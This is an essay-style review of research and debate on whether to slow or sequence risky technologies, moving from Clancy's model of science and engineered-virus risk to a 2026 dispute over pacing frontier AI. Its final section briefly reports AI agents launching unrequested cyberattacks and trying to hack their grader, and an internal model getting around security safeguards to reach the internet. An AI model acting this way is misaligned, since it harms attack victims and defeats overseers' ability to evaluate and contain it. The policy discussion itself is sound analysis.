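*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates the effects of faster science using forecasts of one danger, engineered viruses. Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks what would happen if all science stopped for a year. People would eventually be a little poorer and less healthy, but it would also take a year longer before small groups could engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones.

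He begins with a parent whose child will be born as this dangerous period starts. Another year of science exposes the child and a future grandchild to one more year of danger each. If the added risk of death is d a year, the total loss is 2d of a lifetime. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. Higher income is worth 0.125% of a lifetime and better health 0.261%, for a total of 0.386%. The year of science is therefore worthwhile if d is below half of that, or about 0.2%.

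Clancy's full model includes everyone and counts effects far into the future. In the model, a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world, so the average person benefits after 74 years. An engineered virus could spread in weeks. Later effects count for less because Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends are no longer a guide.

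His figures for the danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated and forecast threats to humanity. Half of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-term forecasting contests, and the others were experts in various fields. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at some point by 2100. The median biosecurity expert gave 10.25%. Clancy converts such answers into the extra risk of death each year and calculates how much good an average dollar spent on science does, compared with giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year:

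| Forecast | Added risk of death each year | Value of a dollar of science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 |

Clancy's preferred model gives a lower return of about 70 and a break-even risk of 0.12%. The experts forecast a danger equivalent to an additional pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years. Even then, science would do much more good than harm. The danger would have to be four times worse than they expect to cancel the benefits.

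The results above leave out human extinction, on which the two groups disagree far more. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of about 0.0002% a year from engineered diseases, while the experts' imply about 0.0228%, more than a hundred times as much. In one version of the model, slower science is better on the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but there were only 14 biosecurity experts and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

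Anyone who values the future as Bostrom did in 2003 would reach the same answer using either group's risk estimate. By his arithmetic, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value. The superforecasters' estimated annual risk of two in a million is 2,000 times larger, so a year's delay would be well worth it if it removed one year of that risk.

But a delay might not remove any danger, because faster science could also end the dangerous period sooner. Suppose the period would otherwise last from 2038 to 2088. If an extra year's progress makes it start and end a year earlier, people still face 50 years of danger. If only the start moves, for instance because the defence will come from AI companies whose pace doesn't depend on university science, they face 51. If the start moves a year earlier but better vaccines bring the end two years earlier, they face 49. In Clancy's main model,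 faster science moves only the start, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect faster progress to bring safety sooner. Most of their disagreement comes from this assumption.

### Whether people would buy enough safety

There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy cites research showing that health has taken a growing share of research spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, as the catalytic converter did. Reducing the risk of extinction, like removing carbon dioxide, benefits every country, so each has less reason to pay for it. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly 0.0001% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much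 higher, because Ord's estimate leaves out the cost of regulation.

Rivalry is a more serious problem, because it can make people spend their wealth on dangerous technology instead of safety. A contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, argues that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the danger will rise and then fall unless countries coordinate. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that compete to build AGI. They find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the conditions of the race.

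Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is conceivable, given that the Cold War lasted more than forty years.

### Whether the danger will fall

Bostrom's case for safety and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed both require the danger to become very small eventually. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and raising the chance of survival today by one percentage point is worth about 10 years instead of 10 million. Speed wouldn't save humanity either, because no safe period would ever arrive. The benefits to people in the next few centuries would then matter much more, and most of them are reasons to favour progress.

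The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert that the danger will fall without defending the claim. *Summary* (Harris 2023) presents Thorstad's argument as a challenge to the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The tournament offers slight evidence against him, since the experts' forecasts imply that the annual chance of a major engineered pandemic will rise from 0.18% in the 2020s to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.05%. But the last figure may partly reflect their expectation that AI will have transformed the world by then, which could be dangerous in other ways.

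### How much future lives should count

Someone can reach Bostrom's conclusion even if they count future lives for far less than present ones. On his lower estimate, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. If each counted for a trillionth as much as a person alive today, together they would still count for about twelve times as much as everyone now alive. People who find this absurd may reasonably doubt the method, since it multiplies a very small weight by a very large number that nobody can check.

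Discounting by date has a much greater effect. If a life matters 1% less for each year it lies in the future, a year's delay loses about 1% of the future's value. One percentage point of survival is then worth only a year or two of delay. Few philosophers defend such a rate as a moral principle, because it implies that one death today matters more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years. Ord finds it troubling to defend faster progress by discounting, since people today would benefit while people at the end of history would lose. Clancy's 2% rate is easier to defend. He thinks future people matter as much as we do, but he discounts because nobody can predict how today's science will affect them.

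Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends less on this question, because they assume that governments discount the future by 2% a year and still find that growth can lead governments to buy safety. They calculate that making society richer affects safety policy in much the same way as making it more patient. But anyone deciding whether to speed up science still has to put a value on the future. Under the experts' forecasts, that version of Clancy's model implies that someone who values the future at 50 years of present welfare should favour faster science and someone who values it at 200 years should oppose it, even if they agree about every danger and benefit.

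## Slowing some technologies and changing their order

Governments can usually introduce a single dangerous technology gradually without slowing the rest of science. They can also try to ensure that protection against it arrives first. Both policies fit the selective stance, and both can make sense whatever value people place on future generations.

### The value of keeping an option open

The economic argument for introducing technologies gradually comes from research on the natural environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that people who expect to learn more later have an extra reason to postpone a step they can't undo.

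OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an invented example in which a government can clear a forest for farming or keep it. Farming earns 40 in the first period and 100 in the second. The forest provides benefits worth 10 in the first period. By the second, scientists will know whether it contains valuable genetic material. The forest will be worth 200 if it does and 20 if it doesn't.

| Decision | Forest proves valuable (40%) | Forest proves ordinary (60%) | Average |
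|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Keep it forever | 210 | 30 | 102 |
| Wait, then choose | 210 | 110 | 150 |

A government that compares only the top two rows will clear the forest. It would do better to wait, because it could then keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. If it waited but learned nothing, it would clear the forest in the second period and get only 110. The information is therefore worth 40, an amount economists call the quasi-option value.

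Waiting isn't always right. If the chance that the forest is valuable were below 30%, the government should clear it now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that the original argument only lowered the estimated benefit of irreversible actions and never forbade them. Few studies estimate how much the option to wait matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option to learn justified more conservation, but had less effect than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

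### Why a more powerful technology may need a slower start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that speeds up growth in every industry but might have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new one has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In their example, the initial chance is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

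Under their best plan, the new technology starts in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and spreads slowly at first. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Their formula implies that at either rate, only 3 to 5% of industries should be using the new technology after 20 years. After 40 years, about 78% should be using it at the slower rate of improvement, but only about 30% at the faster rate.

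There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly, odd as that seems. First, a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, when the long-run benefits are enormous, losing the first few years of them matters little compared with irreversible damage. This reason resembles Bostrom's argument about the distant future.

The result holds only if the damage in an industry would exceed everything the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure also comes from a rather extreme case. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, barely above the 3.8% rate of improvement. As the two rates become equal, the best amount of adoption falls to zero.

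Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across industries. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that badly damaged democracy. A separate tax for each industry could correct both mistakes, but the government would need to know how much harm each industry might do. A single tax rate would delay adoption in every industry without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest combining a tax with a regulatory sandbox, which in their model keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaves the others free to use it.

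### Harms that people discover only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is often wrong. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

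*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, and has a 30% chance of also doing damage worth 4 in each. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But everyone then knows whether it is harmful and can stop if it is, so the second period brings 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average. The total is 0.5, so people should adopt it immediately even though they expect to lose at first.

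If they can't stop, they lose another 0.2 in the second period and should not adopt the technology at all. At a 20% chance of harm, the best plan when nobody can stop is to adopt it in about two-thirds of the economy at first. This gives a good chance of discovering the harm while a third of the economy can still avoid it.

Fisher and Hanemann had answered an earlier version of this objection. They argue that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil, but people usually learn about environmental damage through research, which requires no drilling. Even when some use is necessary, a small trial may reveal most of the harm, and then the need to learn from use is a reason only for that trial. Gans also favours small experiments over a pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), because people can still limit the damage.

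It can be hard to tell in advance whether people will be able to stop using a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

### Limits on pace

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand a technology in each period and changes as people learn from using the technology and from waiting. For example, a regulator might allow a new AI system for diagnosing patients into 1% of hospitals in the first year, then let that share double after every year without a serious fault. If there were no such faults, the system would reach all hospitals in the eighth year. If one came to light in the third year, only 4% of hospitals would be using the system.

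The regulator sets a speed limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology and knew only what it knows now. The company may know more, but it may also ignore some of the harm to others or gain more than its share of the benefits, which would incline it to go too fast. If such a company chooses to stay below the limit, it has either learned something discouraging or wants to be able to stop later, and its caution benefits society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator is unsure what the company will learn and how much risk it wants to take.

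They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to change it partway through. A company that expects the regulator to change a rule may behave differently from the start, for instance by expanding early to influence the next rule.

Limiting the pace of a technology is better than banning it when people can survive its first failures and learn from them, because a ban gives up both the benefits and the lessons. A ban is right for mirror bacteria, because their first escape might be irreversible. A limit is better than a tax when the regulator can't tell how much a company stands to gain, since a company that expects a fortune will pay the tax and rush ahead. A tax is more practical for carbon dioxide, because regulators can estimate the harm from each tonne and there are far too many emitters to set a pace for each.

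The proofs assume a single company and a regulator who wants what is best for society and can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide it. They also point out that going slowly gives people time to develop protections, such as vaccines or safer versions of the technology.

### Making protection arrive first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). For instance, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many countries could attack with it. The hope of making aggression impractical is much older. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states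 and taught the states under attack to defend themselves.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for governing innovation. They argue that governments usually judge technologies one at a time and should also consider how one technology changes the risk from another. Some technologies are defensive, such as vaccine platforms, which protect people from engineered pathogens by letting manufacturers quickly adapt a tested vaccine to a new virus. Others make a dangerous technology safer, as when companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. A third kind replaces the dangerous technology, as solar panels can replace coal. Governments already favour low-emission energy for this reason, so the approach has a precedent. Sandbrink and colleagues think it could guide research funding, regulation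 and the choices of charities and companies.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the speed of research. Suppose many people will be able to engineer deadly viruses in 10 years, a vaccine platform that can stop them will be ready in 15, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 5%. Halving the speed of all research would lengthen the gap to ten years and raise the risk to nearly 10%, while doubling it would lower the risk to about 2.5%. Speeding up the platform by three years and delaying the dangerous methods by two would remove the risk without changing the pace of other research.

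### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar policy in November 2023 and called it d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. In passages quoted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead inventors to the right technologies. He wants more inventions that help people protect themselves without depending on a powerful authority. He thinks freedom does best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, which is hard to invade but still easy to trade with.

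Buterin's defensive acceleration can include a pause in AI development. He treats superintelligent AI as a special danger, and hopes that people can keep control by merging with AI through devices such as brain-computer interfaces. In a January 2025 update he also considered restrictions, beginning with making those who use, deploy and develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that were too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working without weekly approval from several international bodies, which could approve only all the chips or none.

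### Nielsen's wise optimism

The physicist Michael Nielsen likes Buterin's vision but doubts that it goes far enough. He compares a foolish optimist to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong, whereas a wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and looks for a treatment. Nielsen calls his own position "coceleration", because it would speed up both safety and the technologies that make safety necessary. He rejects despair partly because he thinks optimists make the future, since they have the drive to act.

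Nielsen regards safety as something a society can produce too little of. Markets produce plenty of it when customers notice the harm quickly and can blame the seller. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, partly because crashes are terrible for business. Markets do much worse at preventing harms that are slow or fall on outsiders, such as those from asbestos and smog. Nielsen expects many of the dangers from superintelligent AI to be of these kinds.

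Nielsen's main complaint about d/acc is therefore that Buterin never explains how to make protection profitable. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He also doubts that people can sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones, since many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive.

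Nielsen's deepest doubt concerns "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of destroying civilisation. If the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, defence against them may be impossible, and the only protection would be for nobody to discover them. Buterin's proposal includes no way to avoid such discoveries. Nielsen hasn't found a convincing one either, and he says nobody is close to a full programme for producing enough safety.

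### Shared knowledge and unforeseen uses

The same knowledge often serves both attack and defence. Doctors who use viruses to deliver gene therapy need to understand how a virus evades the immune system, and so would someone designing a pandemic. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, tried to prevent harmful uses by leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. As a result, the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But the developers published the model and its training code, and Nielsen thinks others could quickly undo the precaution by training it on the missing viruses.

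This is a serious objection to some vaccine research, but it doesn't apply to all protection. Installing air filters and testing sewage don't teach anyone to build a virus, and both work against many diseases. Nielsen compares such measures to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. People protected themselves from fire by changing building materials, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes, not by inventing a safe match. Funders who worry about helping attackers can favour such measures.

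Shared knowledge is a harder problem for staged adoption, because limiting how widely people use a technology doesn't limit what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, treats research as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. If one user is enough to cause a catastrophe, the limit has to apply to the research.

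Planners may also fail to predict what people will use a technology for. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and molecular biology as well as nuclear weapons, and nobody could have separated these uses when physicists were developing the theory. Slowing a dangerous technology may even delay a protective one that depends on it.

It is therefore safer to leave most basic science alone and intervene when a dangerous use is close enough to describe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's paper, suggests that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. Staged adoption requires less foresight because regulators can tighten or relax the limit as new uses appear, though they still have to guess which industries to begin with.

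### Rivals

If one country gives up a dangerous technology, another may build it. How much this matters depends on where the harm falls. When the harm stays in the country that adopts the technology, a cautious country can learn from a reckless one, as the United States learned about thalidomide from births abroad. But if the harm would spread everywhere, a country that holds back can delay it by no more than its lead over its rivals, and it may lose its influence over what happens next.

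This objection applies much less to protective technology. A vaccine platform works against a virus from any country's laboratory, and a government can pay for one without anybody else's agreement. This is the best argument for Buterin's emphasis on building defences. But some defences alarm rivals. A missile shield that let one country attack without fear of retaliation could make war more likely, even if its builders only wanted to be safe. Governments should therefore prefer defences that don't make attacking easier, such as vaccines, and share them.

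### Who does the steering

Anyone with the power to slow one technology and favour another can abuse it. An established company might lobby for a speed limit that mainly holds back newcomers, and an arms manufacturer can describe almost any weapon as defensive. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof does not cover such abuse, because it assumes an honest regulator.

Enforcement may also require surveillance. This has helped make aviation and nuclear technology safer, but it carries the same risk of abuse as Bostrom's plan for worldwide monitoring. Nielsen hopes technical design can limit this risk. For example, encryption could let a company check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without learning what else the customer is making, and similar methods could let inspectors verify a nuclear warhead without seeing how it works. He admits nobody yet knows how to build such protections into surveillance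 in general.

Buterin's answer is to avoid concentrating power. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group monopolise it. Nielsen objects that Buterin's followers are unusually suspicious of central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what other people think. He also doubts that open technology spreads power as widely as its supporters hope, because few people have the skill or money to modify it.

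Buterin also found that communities have trouble deciding together what to discourage. He advised a scheme in which members of the Ethereum community helped divide money among projects, and he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it. Many people hated the change. This is only one case, but it suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on paying for protection than on restricting what is dangerous. Bad restrictions also tend to do more harm than bad grants, because they can keep a useful technology from everyone rather than just waste money. Governments should therefore require stronger evidence for a restriction than for a grant, and set a date by which they must justify the restriction again.

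## A live test: how fast to build more capable AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for limits on his own company's products. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. This is a form of the selective stance, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years but thinks that building it too fast is reckless. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Many people in this debate stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from its outcome.

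### How near the danger is

Two developments persuaded Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI systems have become good at helping to build their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

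The other development was an incident involving OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attacks injured nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with what people want, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

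This is a specific prediction, and a small version of the harm has already happened. People could recover from this harm. He expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful, and the fear of extinction, which Yudkowsky and Soares share, depends on that further claim.

Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, a guest article by the think tank Institute for Progress, finds three claims in an open letter that called for the ability to pace AI development. The claims are that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow down is a good way to reduce the risk. A critic of the letter needs to reject only one of them. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, argued in September that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*,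 has come to doubt that such an explosion is the right thing to argue about.

The two sides also mean different things by "fast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of pacing want rapid progress but picture it as much slower than supporters expect. If the opponents are right about what is coming, companies would seldom reach a speed limit, so it would do little good or harm.

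### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

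That is a good argument for waiting until now, but it doesn't count against a pause today. If current models are so informative, researchers could learn from them while nobody built stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for other reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

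He also thinks the risk of disaster depends on developers' choices rather than being fixed. If they train their models carefully and hold back a model when something looks wrong, he thinks the risk can be "very small". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence.

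### What he would put into law

Part 2 proposes five principles for legislation on the most capable models:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the dangers each time it began training a new model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every such model. The government could block its release and even its training.
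- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

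Koh and Sanguanmoo analyse speed limits that control how widely people use a technology. Amodei's waiting period instead controls how soon a company can use a model to build the next one, so it could slow research without keeping the model from customers.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It will try a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it has delayed the training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

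*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. On the day Part 2 appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

### What slowing down would cost

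Amodei's own hopes for medicine suggest that delaying advanced AI could lead to many deaths. If it would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would mean about 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of everyone alive. Counting only people now alive, somebody who puts the risk of extinction below 0.25% should oppose the delay. Somebody who puts it at 10% should accept the delay if the extra year of research would remove more than a fortieth of that risk. Twenty million is probably too high for a short delay, because clinical trials and building hospitals take time however clever the AI is.

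Ravi Kumar S, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, opposed slowing down in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026), an opinion piece for Time. His company helps businesses use AI, and he told investors in October that this work was part of a "multibillion-dollar opportunity" (Gandharv, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*, 2026). But pacing would not necessarily hurt such a company. Businesses could keep adopting existing models, and some versions of pacing would move computing power from research to customers.

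Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's first essay within hours, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to build AI. Amodei also wants strong export controls to keep such chips out of China, so Nvidia could lose sales under Amodei's plan even if American companies bought as many chips as before.

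According to Parekh, Washington called Amodei's first essay a hoax. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled because Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have followed his lead. Trump's government has still accepted part of Amodei's plan. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

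The danger of falling behind China depends on the size of the American lead. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. According to Stanton, Amodei would protect that lead by blocking chip shipments to China, stopping Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, and preventing the theft or copying of models. If this works, American companies would have time to slow down. But it could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate on safety, and Amodei wants that cooperation too.

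Countries that don't build the most advanced models face a different choice. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say India's more immediate concern is getting more people to use AI and managing the consequences. If American companies waited to build better models, Indians could still gain a great deal from existing ones, but any benefits from better models would reach them later.

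Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that even an accelerationist should want pacing, because "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power is an example of how this could be true. Japan and Germany closed working reactors after the accident at Fukushima, so builders might have ended up with more reactors if they had accepted a slower start in return for fewer accidents. Similarly, if a swarm of AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, governments might ban far more than Amodei wants to restrict. An accelerationist who finds this persuasive should ask how likely such an accident is, which requires examining the specific dangers.

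### Whether pacing is enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, supports most of Amodei's measures but thinks they would buy far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland gives the group's estimates of how much each would delay two milestones:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
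|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay.

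*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also for the AI Futures Project, proposes a stronger limit. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. From January 2027, companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, and would move the rest to uses such as safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean expect this to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but they think that is most likely still too short to prevent AI from taking over.

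Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan allows for failed talks, but it uses up some of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. The group also has a stake in the debate, because its reputation depends partly on its forecasts of dangerously rapid progress.

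Häggström would stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, then changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. A driver who can't see the edge may go over it at either speed. The comparison is weaker if researchers can learn where the danger begins by studying current models, as Amodei believes. Driving slowly enough to stop in time might then be reasonable.

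The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a pause could be a blunder, because development might later resume in worse conditions. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he describes pacing as choosing a speed that institutions can cope with and adjusting it as their ability to cope changes. He complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. Until someone spells that out, supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents can attack restrictions that nobody has proposed.

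### What a regulator can promise

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines whether pacing AI development could limit both danger and delay. He models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements.

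A regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed about 4.9% a month across three leading companies. To keep a foreign rival from catching up, it also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan counts both the state risk of having a powerful model in the world and the risk from each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both, and what researchers learn from one model also protects people from later ones.

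Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.84 times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.94 months, and the researchers would need at least 5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

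He also finds a plan that works if safety research is somewhat better than this minimum. The company spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it can match its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and most of the rest can go on improving safety. What the regulator can promise depends on how unproductive safety research might be:

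| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Value customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of Gan's assumption | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

In each of the last two rows, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8% if productivity is exactly that low. In the 69% case, the customers' losses are worse than they look, because the company serves no customers for the first 30 months.

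Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator can't base a promise on Amodei's "gold mine," which Gan describes as a reason for optimism. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, no rule can guarantee limits on both danger and delay, and the regulator has to choose between them. A firm limit on danger would delay milestones by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter of it. A fixed schedule would keep the delay to a year but leave the danger unknown.

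Slowing down can increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, one set of limits on capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live longer with each dangerous model. Under the same condition, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company's computing power would keep growing, letting it pass through the most dangerous stages faster afterwards. The estimate for the pause assumes that going faster wouldn't make each step more dangerous, which is doubtful.

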